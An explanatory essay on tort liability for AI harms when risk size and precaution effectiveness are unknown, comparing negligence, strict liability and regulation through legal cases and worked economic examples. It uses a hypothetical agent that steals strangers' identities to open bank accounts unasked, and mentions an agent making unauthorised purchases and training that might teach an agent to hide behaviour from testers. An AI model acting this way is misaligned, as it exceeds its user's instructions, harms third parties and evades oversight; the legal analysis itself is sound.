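# Liability for AI harms when the size of the risk and the effect of safety measures are unknown

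## Tort law and deep uncertainty: the basic terms

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, sue whoever is responsible. It covers car accidents, medical malpractice, trespass and injuries from faulty products. In the United States it is mostly common law, which judges have built up case by case. It applies to new technologies without a new statute, so AI companies are already subject to it. People disagree about how well it suits them, because nobody knows how dangerous the most capable AI systems are or how much the available safety measures help. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should still be the main way to govern AI. He was replying to three colleagues who saw it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

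Suppose a small online trader subscribes to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out computer tasks with little supervision, and tells it to make money. Several banks pay a bonus for opening an account, so the agent collects the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of four hundred strangers from leaked databases and opens accounts in their names. The trader never asked for that. The developer, the company that built the agent, had trained it to refuse fraud and had seen nothing like this in testing. Before the launch, no one could have said whether such a theft would happen once in a thousand uses or once in a billion, or which further safeguard would have stopped it.

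The case is invented, but Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a similar one, in which a model defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. It also reports a minor real incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without being instructed to.

### A negligence claim, element by element

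The strangers' most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), civil suits over break-ins by autonomous agents would most likely depend on negligence too. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is a question of law, which a judge decides. Courts recognise a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The duty is much narrower for other kinds of harm, which is a problem for most of the four hundred, because they lost money, time and sleep. In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on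 an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly. New York's highest court refused compensation because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. Ramakrishnan concludes that, under orthodox doctrine, a developer whose agent commits fraud is in the same legal position as those accountants. He calls the result a "remedial black hole".

The rule has exceptions. In 2023 the same court let a claim go ahead against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, stressing that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a danger. An exception that depends on warning signs would help claimants least in a case like the trader's, where nobody had any warning.

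To get past this obstacle, suppose the agent also used one woman's identity to order prescription drugs. The orders entered her medical file, and a hospital that relied on the file gave her a drug that made her seriously ill. Bodily injury falls under the general duty.

She must next show breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The jury decides this, and courts often frame the question as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would probably avert. In practice the inquiry is narrow. *Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil, 2024) points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth taking or the car was too big. The equivalent question for AI is whether the developer took the usual steps: fine-tuning (further training towards the desired behaviour), red-teaming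 (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses) and evaluations of what the system can do. Weil thinks that a developer that took these steps would probably escape liability if someone later got round the safeguards and ran an internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Ramakrishnan is more hopeful for plaintiffs. Where a model has behaved outrageously, he expects them to find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. He cites a Florida federal court's refusal in 2025 to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. That ruling is weak support because a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at such an early stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

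RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) lists the two parts of causation separately. One part, factual causation, means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. So the woman has to name a precaution the developer should have taken and prove that it would have kept the agent from using her identity. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect plaintiffs to struggle with this because preventing such failures is an unsolved technical problem. Plaintiffs would have an easier case against a developer that skipped precautions the rest of the industry takes.

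Proximate causation means the link between breach and injury is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible, which usually depends on what was foreseeable. Here, an agent's improvised plan and a hospital's trust in a false file both come between the developer's conduct and the illness. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats this difficulty as general, because AI systems take actions that nobody explicitly programmed and that neither developers nor deployers (the companies or people who put a system to use) can wholly foresee.

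The last element is damage, which the woman has suffered. If the banks' fraud filters had blocked every application and nobody had lost anything, there would ordinarily be no negligence claim, however alarming the episode.

The victims could also sue the trader, who is the deployer here. People who delegate work can be liable in their own right for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) extends both theories to AI agents. But a small trader may well be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, and developers have more money.

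### Strict liability, damages and externalities

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm they cause regardless of how careful they were. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, but does not have to prove breach by identifying a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Strict liability has two main forms.

One covers abnormally dangerous activities. Blasting with dynamite is the textbook example, and a closely related rule covers people who keep tigers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires that the activity carry a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful, and that it be out of the ordinary. The older *Restatement (Second)* lists six factors, including the activity's value to the community, which would favour AI developers. Weil and colleagues judged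 in 2024 that most courts would be unlikely to extend the doctrine to AI agents unless some major event pushed them to. A judge has to find the risk highly significant before the doctrine applies, so a court that uses it cannot wholly avoid asking how dangerous AI is.

The other form is products liability, which holds commercial sellers liable for injuries from defective products. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's own design. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, and a warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions. Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. For design defects, courts often ask whether a better design was available, which repeats much of the negligence inquiry. The trader's agent did not depart from its design, so its victims would have to show that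 the design or the warnings were defective. They would also have to show that the agent is a product and not a service, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved that question for software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product.

If a human employee had stolen the identities to help the business, the employer might have had to pay under vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that makes one person liable for another's tort. Weil and colleagues found no court that had applied it to an AI agent.

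A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, money that makes up for the loss. A court may also award punitive damages, to punish or deter. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview from 2024, Weil explains that American courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits their ratio to the compensatory award. English courts allow punitive damages in only a few kinds of case.

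Economists justify damages with the idea of an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. The developer collected a subscription and the trader stood to collect the bonuses, but the four hundred strangers took part in neither deal, so the subscription price did not reflect their losses. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) sees the same pattern in advanced AI generally, with developers and their customers taking most of the benefit while third parties bear most of the risk. Making the developer pay damages internalises the cost, which gives the developer a reason to count the strangers' losses as its own.

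### Two unknowns

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that people can measure. In one of his examples, a champagne producer knows from experience what share of bottles will burst, and so can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of business. An insurer does much the same with house fires. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations that are too unusual to group with others, so no such frequency is available.

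*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) applies Knight's idea to AI, where knowledge of the possible harms and estimates of their probability and severity are incomplete. A related term, deep uncertainty, describes a state in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible.

With AI, the size of the risk and the effect of precautions are separate uncertainties. The size of the risk means how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The effect of a precaution is how much it lowers that probability or severity.

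A developer can know how likely a harm is without knowing whether a safety measure would prevent it, or the reverse. Suppose a developer runs its agent a million times in a realistic simulation, and the agent steals identities in thirty of the runs. The developer now has a fair idea of how likely the theft is, but it may still have no idea whether more training would remove the behavior or only teach the agent to hide it from testers. In contrast, blocking the agent from every form that asks for a Social Security number would almost certainly prevent the theft, however likely it was, but would make the agent much less useful.

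For real AI systems, there is little good evidence on either the size of the risk or the effect of precautions. In the interview, Filan remarks that many people put the chance of doom from AI development above 10 percent, while Weil works with one in a million for a single system. These are estimates of different risks, and neither is based on a record of past accidents. On precautions, Ramakrishnan quotes a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its testers needed longer and more sophisticated attacks to break the best safeguards, but they had found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) write in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes also remains uncertain. They used a structured survey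 of 24 experts to identify the most promising measures.

Disagreement differs from deep uncertainty, in which nobody has an estimate worth defending. Two engineers disagree if one is sure that the agent will never steal and the other is sure that it will steal every week. They can bet against each other, and a good test will show that at least one of them is wrong.

The difference matters for liability because the effect of threatened damages on a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. A developer that is unsure has some reason to be careful, but one that is confident there is no danger has very little, as Weil concedes to Filan. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, so that they also have to convince an insurer that the danger is low.

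### Four instruments

Prescriptive rules tell developers which precautions to take, such as testing every agent for fraud before release. Whoever writes the rule must know, before any harm has happened, how well a precaution works and enough about the size of the risk to judge whether the precaution is worth its cost.

Prior approval, which is used for new medicines, forbids release until a regulator is satisfied. The regulator can let the developer choose the precautions, but must judge how much risk remains once they are in place. It therefore has to assess both the size of the risk and the effect of the safety measures for each AI system before release.

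A tax on risk charges developers in proportion to the danger they create, whether or not harm follows. The tax authority must therefore estimate the risk in advance. Weil tells Filan that this is feasible for carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage. AI has no such unit, since two models of equal size may differ greatly in how carefully their developers built them. To reward the more careful developer, the authority also needs to know the effect of precautions.

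Liability makes developers pay after the harm. No official has to estimate the size of the risk beforehand to compensate the victims, since a court can add up their actual losses. Where an accident could easily have been much worse, Weil would have the court estimate that risk too, after the fact, and award punitive damages for it. The government also need not know in advance which steps would make a system safe, which Weil tells Filan is the key advantage of liability. Under negligence, the court must decide in hindsight whether a precaution the developer omitted was worth taking and would have worked, but it can skip that question once a judge or legislature has decided that strict liability applies. Before any harm occurs, the developer has to guess at both the size of the risk and the effect of safety measures when it decides whether to release the agent. Weil thinks the leading labs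 are better placed to guess than Congress is, though he grants that even they do not know how to build safe systems.

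## The argument that liability works without agreement on the size of the risk

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, had defended the idea, partly because he thought it was too early to rely on tort law for a technology that nobody fully understands. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, accepted that description of the technology and drew the opposite conclusion. As numbered premises, his argument runs:

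1. Rules that bind developers before any harm has happened need agreement on how large the risk is and how much society should pay to reduce it.
2. There is no such agreement about AI. Some researchers expect catastrophe soon, and others think these fears are overblown.
3. Courts assess liability after harm, so what developers pay grows with the risk that shows itself in actual injuries.
4. Developers who expect to pay will use what they know to reduce the risk.

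If all four premises hold, a government can give developers good reason to be careful without settling the dispute about the size of the risk. Weil and Frazier both accept premise 2. Premise 1 is too strong if taken literally, since legislatures often pass rules without agreeing on much. Weil's worry is that such rules will be either too weak to help or too strict for the danger. Premises 3 and 4 depend on a result from the economics of accidents.

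### Why damages can follow a risk that nobody agreed on

To an economist, a developer takes the right amount of care when it minimises the cost of its precautions plus the expected cost of accidents. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this sum as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Under strict liability, a developer pays for its own precautions and pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and the cheapest choice for the developer is the best one for society. Premise 3 is most secure under strict liability because the court only has to observe h, whereas under negligence it must also judge the developer's care.

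Suppose an accident would do $200 million of harm, and a precaution costing $1 million would halve its probability. If the true probability is 2 percent, the precaution saves $2 million in expected harm and is worth buying. If the true probability is 0.2 percent, it saves only $0.2 million and is a waste of money. The break-even point is 1 percent. (The example treats the precaution's effect as known, which for AI it usually is not.)

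Suppose there are ten developers, five with a probability of 2 percent and five with 0.2 percent. A regulator who knows only the average, 1.1 percent, has to apply it to everyone. Since it is just above the break-even point, the regulator orders all ten to buy the precaution. Under strict liability, the five dangerous developers buy it because each expects to save $2 million in damages, and the five safer ones do not. The table shows the total expected cost of precautions and accidents.

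| Policy | Five developers at 2% | Five developers at 0.2% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule and no liability | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |
| Everyone must buy the precaution | $15 million | $6 million | $21 million |
| Strict liability, and developers know their own risk | $15 million | $2 million | $17 million |

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, proved that a regulator who cannot observe each party's circumstances does best to set the standard that would suit a party of average risk. Safer parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

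A tax on risk would do no better than the rule here. A tax authority that could not tell the ten developers apart would have to charge each for the average risk, which is $2.2 million without the precaution and $1.1 million with it. All ten would buy the precaution, as they would under the rule. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) finds that taxes create inefficient incentives when they cannot practically reflect everything that affects expected harm.

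In the same example, someone who puts the probability at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both support a rule requiring the $1 million precaution, because both figures are above the break-even point. If a measure with the same effect cost only $10,000, it would be worth buying at any probability above 0.01 percent. Weil accepts that some rules would clearly pass a cost-benefit test, but he thinks labs that expected to be liable would very likely do what those rules require anyway. So premise 1 matters most for expensive precautions, such as delaying a release by six months to wait for better tools for understanding the model, an example he gave Filan.

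### A developer with the wrong estimate

The $17 million total assumes that every developer knows its own risk. Suppose one of the dangerous developers believes its risk is 0.2 percent when it is actually 2 percent. It compares the $1 million price of the precaution with $0.2 million in expected savings and skips it. Its expected damages are $4 million, but it does not know that when it decides. Liability moves the job of estimating the risk from the regulator to the developer, who can also get it wrong.

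Each such mistake adds $1 million to the total. If four of the five dangerous developers make it, liability does no better than the uniform rule. If all five make it, the total is $22 million, the same as with no liability. If no developer can tell which group it belongs to, all ten assume the average of 1.1 percent and buy the precaution, so liability again matches the rule. In this example, liability beats the rule only if developers know something about their own systems that the regulator does not.

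A mistaken developer would learn slowly from experience. If the 2 percent applies to each release, a developer has about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten releases without an accident. At 0.2 percent, the chance is 98 percent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, although an optimistic company may well treat it as proof of safety.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that the companies that release models most enthusiastically may be those that judge their models the safest, however irrationally. They compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction. They would therefore require every company developing sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk. Weil was answering them in 2024.

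Weil's main reply is compulsory insurance. When Filan objected that insurers may not know what to avoid either, Weil answered that a regulator writing detailed rules would need to know even more. He also conceded that a lab might release a system that looked safe given everything anyone could have known, and that the system could still kill everyone. He thinks only an outright ban on such systems would solve that.

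The arithmetic also gives Weil some support. A developer that wrongly puts the risk at 0.2 percent will still buy any equally effective measure that costs less than $0.2 million. Its error only changes decisions about measures costing between $0.2 million and $2 million. A rule that required only the cheap measures would therefore add little, except at a company that thinks the risk is practically zero. Weil had such a company in mind when he told Filan that Meta might not be much deterred, because Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not really believe in existential risk.

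### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of Weil's case. They agree that courts can adapt better than regulators when technology changes quickly, because a court considers each case after the harm and does not have to keep a rulebook up to date. They also think industry would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. But they would probably choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one, and they call tort's role "subsidiary".

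*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares liability with regulation on four considerations: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation as well. AI resembles the typical tort in some ways and these hazardous activities in others.

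In his companion paper, Shavell asks how much an authority could know about the chance that a tree in his backyard will damage his neighbour's garage. The tree's owner knows more about that risk than an authority does, and AI developers similarly know more about the risks of their systems than an agency does. This favours liability, though less strongly than for the tree, because developers are also unsure how their systems will behave.

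Shavell also considers the case where only the regulator knows something that affects everyone's risk. If the danger is much greater than private parties think, regulation can do better than liability. Espionage may be an example for AI, because a government can know more than any lab about which foreign agencies are trying to steal models. Weil accepts that labs may be unable to keep out hackers who work for a state, and that this may justify some prescriptive rules along with direct government help.

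**Ability to pay** favours regulation once the possible harm exceeds what a developer owns. If a developer has only $50 million, the precaution in the example saves it just $0.5 million in expected damages, even if it knows that the true probability is 2 percent. Weil proposes to address this with punitive damages after smaller accidents.

Liability gives developers less reason to take precautions when they can escape suit. A developer at 2 percent saves the full $2 million only if its victims always sue and win. If they do so less than half the time, it saves less than $1 million and skips the precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, or which system was used. Several companies may also have contributed to the harm, sometimes in different countries. Tran imagines a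 Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the law on the American company's responsibility is unsettled.

Developers can also avoid paying for harm spread thinly over many people, because a victim has no reason to sue if the lawsuit costs more than the loss. Shavell points out that this can happen even when a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm would certainly have prevented it.

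Weil replies that AI harms are easier to trace than harms from climate change, where carbon taxes make more sense. Nobody can connect a particular flood to a particular ton of carbon dioxide, but an injury from AI usually comes from a specific system that somebody released. The reply is persuasive when an agent signs contracts or makes purchases for an identifiable business, because the agent leaves records, but it does not help the person with the stolen login, who has no idea where to look.

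Weil does not claim that liability would work for every harm. He says that misinformation and election interference are unlikely to lead to legal claims, and that damages have little effect on government officials, who respond more to political incentives. A foreign developer may also have no assets in the country where it injures someone. He also excludes harms that reach the victim through a long chain of other people's decisions. In his reply to the three, he gave the example of Meta publishing a model that Chinese labs learn from, after which OpenAI comes under pressure to move faster and releases a system that hurts someone. No court could plausibly make Meta pay, so he thinks that publishing models openly may need direct regulation.

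Courts can partly correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. Shavell shows that if injurers have to pay for a harm h only a fraction q of the time, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. A developer with an even chance of escaping liability would pay twice the harm when held liable. But someone has to estimate q, and no multiplier works for a type of harm that nobody ever traces. Shavell recommends a tax alongside full liability to cover the remaining gap.

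**Administrative costs.** Shavell cites estimates that the legal system incurs a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. In the example with ten developers, expected damages under strict liability come to $12 million. If that average ratio held for cases this large, legal costs would add at least another $12 million, which is three times what liability saved compared with the rule. But legal costs arise only when somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to check on developers whether or not anything goes wrong. Regulation would avoid the cost of lawsuits only if it barred them. Weil opposes that, and van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution about it.

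The best policy in Shavell's model often combines liability and regulation. In his example, the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on who causes it, and the regulator can set only one standard of care. Without liability, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care.

| Assets and chance of being sued | Better policy if only one is available | Best standard if liability also applies |
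|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the regulator can relax the standard because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the standard requires. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to add anything to the standard. On this reasoning, Weil has the better case for harms that victims can trace to a developer with enough money to pay, while his critics have it for harms that are untraceable or too large for the developer to pay for. Much of their dispute is therefore about which kind of harm will be more common.

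### Courts that decide years later

A final judgment can come several years or even decades after a plaintiff files a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then, so judges get few chances to explain how the law applies to a new technology. By the time they do, developers may have replaced the models in question several times. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that slow litigation can help, since companies may take more care to avoid a long lawsuit.

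Weil answers that developers respond to the liability they expect, so liability can change their behavior before any court rules. He wants legislatures to settle the rules early and says that arguing for liability doesn't mean arguing that judges should make the law. His proposal therefore still depends on legislatures, though they would have a simpler decision to make. One example is SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that he helped design. Weil explains that the developer would pay if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Legislators could vote for this without agreeing on how often AI systems will behave that way.

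Even when the rules are clear, delay can weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose the developer in the example expects to pay its $200 million ten years after the accident, and discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. At the time of the accident, the payment is worth about $77 million to it. The precaution saves it $0.77 million, which is less than the price, so it skips a precaution that it would have bought if courts were fast. Interest on the judgment could make up the difference, but American states differ in how much interest they allow.

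Delay also means that jurors judge old decisions with knowledge the developer did not have. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, sympathises with the juror who has to decide whether a company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when it chose safety tests and safeguards in a very young field. It doubts that companies would learn anything useful from the verdict about what reasonable care now requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the jurors would need expert help, and that many leading researchers have close ties to the companies.

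Hindsight could distort decisions under negligence. Suppose juries always find a developer careless if it skipped the $1 million precaution and an accident followed, but never if it bought the precaution. A developer with a 0.7 percent chance of an accident without the precaution would expect to pay $1.4 million in damages if it skipped it, so it would spend the $1 million, even though this would prevent only $0.7 million of expected harm. Every developer whose chance of an accident is between 0.5 and 1 percent would overspend in the same way. This is an extreme case of a problem Shavell describes, in which injurers take excessive care to avoid being mistakenly found negligent.

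Strict liability avoids this problem. The same developer would pay for any accident whether or not it had bought the precaution, so it would correctly decide that the precaution was not worth the money. Companies also would not need to learn from verdicts what reasonable care means. Jurors would still have to decide whether the system caused the injury, which could be hard after ten years.

Hindsight is a problem again if the jury also has to set Weil's punitive damages, which depend on how dangerous the system was when it was released. Weil argues that the jury would be better informed than a regulator setting rules in advance, because the way the system failed reveals something about the risk. He told Filan that jurors should not read too much into the failure, and should ask what risk the developers ought to have seen at release. He accepts that the answers will be rough, and thinks this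 does little harm as long as juries do not consistently err in one direction. But people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so the awards would probably be consistently too high.

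## Negligence and strict liability when no one knows which precautions work

In the examples so far, everyone knows that a $1 million precaution halves the probability of an accident. AI developers seldom know this much about a safeguard, and may not know whether it works at all. Under negligence, this ignorance usually protects the developer, because the victim has to prove that a particular precaution was worth taking. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not the victim can prove this, so it has a reason to find out which precautions work.

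### The Hand formula

American lawyers usually state the negligence comparison as Judge Learned Hand put it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave the barge unattended, because carelessness would reduce what the owner could recover from the companies responsible for the tug.

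Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L that would result, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B < PL. If an attendant costs $100 and there is a 1 percent chance of a $20,000 loss, PL is $200, so an owner who doesn't hire the attendant is negligent.

This version of the formula works only for a precaution that removes the whole risk. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the court should compare B with (P₀ − P₁)L, the expected harm it prevents. The court therefore needs to know how much the precaution lowers the probability.

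Hand could work out what an attendant on board would have prevented. The attendant would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. But the attendant would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored his complaints. Hand therefore counted the attendant's absence against the owner only for the damage from the sinking. A judge deciding what another month of safety training would have done to an AI agent will rarely have such clear evidence.

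According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his 1980 article, the economist Mario Rizzo argued from difficulties like these that tort law cannot achieve efficiency in a world of changing technology, and that strict liability is therefore preferable to negligence. But strict liability still requires weighing costs against uncertain benefits, though the company does this instead of the court.

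### A precaution that may do nothing

Suppose a developer's agent is expected to cause $10 million of harm. A new monitoring system costs $4 million and is equally likely to prevent 80 percent of the harm or none of it. On average it prevents $4 million of harm, which equals its cost, so the Hand formula does not require the developer to install it. A victim would also have trouble proving factual causation, because she has to show that the monitor would more probably than not have prevented her injury, and the chance is only 40 percent. If negligence is the only available claim, the developer pays nothing.

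Now suppose the developer can spend $1 million on a test that shows whether the monitor works. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case the developer can spend $4 million to prevent $8 million of harm. If it doesn't, the developer knows not to spend the $4 million. The test result is worth $2 million on average to a strictly liable developer, so the developer buys the test and gains an average of $1 million after paying for it.

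| What the developer does | Expected cost to it under negligence | Expected cost to it under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10 million |
| Buys the monitor without testing it | $4 million | $10 million |
| Tests the monitor and buys it only if it works | $3 million | $9 million |

The right-hand column is also the total cost to society, because a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm and for its precautions. Testing first is the best policy, but a developer that faces only negligence claims does better by doing nothing. A test showing that the monitor works would even leave that developer worse off, because it would then have a duty to use the monitor.

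The test is worth most when the developer is most unsure whether the monitor works. If the monitor were 90 percent likely to work, the test would be worth only $0.4 million, because the developer would nearly always buy the monitor anyway. Negligence liability would also give the developer a reason to buy it in that case. The monitor would prevent $7.2 million of harm on average, far more than its price, and a victim could show a 72 percent chance that it would have saved her. Strict liability therefore adds little for precautions already known to be good.

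A victim's lawyer might argue that the developer was careless not to run the test, which would have cost $1 million and been worth $2 million. The lawyer would have to prove that such a test was available, and would then face the same 40 percent problem. Running the test after the accident and finding that the monitor works would raise the figure to 80 percent and make the case much stronger, but the victim would have to pay for it.

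Strict liability has this effect only if the developer has a roughly accurate idea of the danger. A developer that believed the expected harm was $4 million would expect even a working monitor to save it only $3.2 million. It would not buy the monitor whatever the test showed, so it would gain nothing from the test.

### The search for new precautions

Weil makes a similar argument about safety research. He expects negligence to require only well-established practices, so he thinks only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better ones.

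The claim depends on how narrowly courts inquire into carelessness. Weil expects that courts will not ask whether it was reasonable, given what anyone knew about safety at the time, to build an AI system with certain high-level features, just as a court would not ask whether a driver needed an SUV. Such features might include an agent's ability to spend money or work for days without supervision, and the choice to include them could matter more than any particular test.

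Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm deciding whether to replace an old crane with a safer one. Under strict liability, the firm may replace it because it would have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, the firm may keep the old crane because it knows a victim would find it hard to prove that a new one was clearly needed.

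Weil also writes that his three opponents accept that only strict liability has this advantage, though their position is more qualified. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that strict liability gives especially clear incentives to go beyond what regulation requires, but that negligence can too, because courts often treat a departure from industry standards as a sign of carelessness. This puts pressure on companies that lag behind common practice and much less on those that already follow it, which are the companies Weil has in mind.

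Courts can require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for not having working radio receivers, which would have let the crews hear storm warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply them. Weil is therefore wrong if he means that negligence can never require more than customary precautions. But radios were already on sale and their use was well understood, and the same reasoning could not have made the owners liable for failing to invent them.

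Strict liability does not fully solve the problem of research either. Suppose ten developers would each gain $2 million from the result of the monitoring test. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single developer would pay $5 million for the test, because most of the benefit would go to the other nine. Weil accepts that most developers will probably underinvest in safety research for this reason, even if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. He suggests prizes and government subsidies.

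### Too much of a risky activity

Some activities remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that people do too much of such an activity under a negligence rule. A driver who takes due care does not pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so he ignores them when he decides how much to drive, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he can expect to pay.

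Under negligence, prices leave out the harm that products cause despite reasonable care. Suppose a thousand runs of an AI agent cost $100 to provide and cause $50 of expected harm to strangers, even when the developer takes all reasonable care. Under negligence, the developer isn't liable for that harm, so competition drives the price down to $100. A customer who values the runs at $120 buys them, although their full cost, including the harm, is $150. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the harm, so the price rises to $150 and the customer doesn't buy them.

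This result depends on the victims being strangers. If the customers themselves suffered the harm and knew the risk, they would take it into account when deciding how much to buy. The choice is also harder when victims can change their own behaviour. Shavell proved that a liability rule cannot induce both sides to behave efficiently if it depends only on the harm and on how careful each side was. Strict liability is the better compromise when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That is probably true of identity theft, since people cannot easily do without a Social Security number.

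In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" when current science cannot predict or prevent a harmful behaviour, because a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites an English judge's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

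These cases show that a court can find a whole activity negligent, but the standard is hard to meet. A model that is useful to millions of people is not too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, the cricket club won because balls were so rarely hit out of the cricket ground.

Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in November 2025 when it answered a suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. Ramakrishnan thinks that pleading impossibility would anger a jury and invite punitive damages. He is probably right, but the evidence also fits Weil's view, because if courts mainly ask whether a developer took the usual steps, a list of those steps is the best defence.

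Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by letting juries infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction. Negligence and strict liability would then differ less when an AI agent steals. They would still differ when the error does not look like a malfunction, as with a plausible but mistaken medical diagnosis.

### Accident law when the odds are ambiguous

In Shavell's models, an injurer knows the probability of an accident. Some economists have replaced that assumption with ambiguity (also called Knightian uncertainty), in which people cannot settle on a single probability.

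Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) covers accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The injurer has a best estimate of the risk but does not fully trust it, and so gives extra weight to the best and worst possible outcomes. Optimists, who weight the best outcome more, generally take less care as the ambiguity grows, while pessimists, who weight the worst more, generally take more. Teitelbaum found that neither negligence nor strict liability is generally efficient, but that ambiguity affects negligence less.

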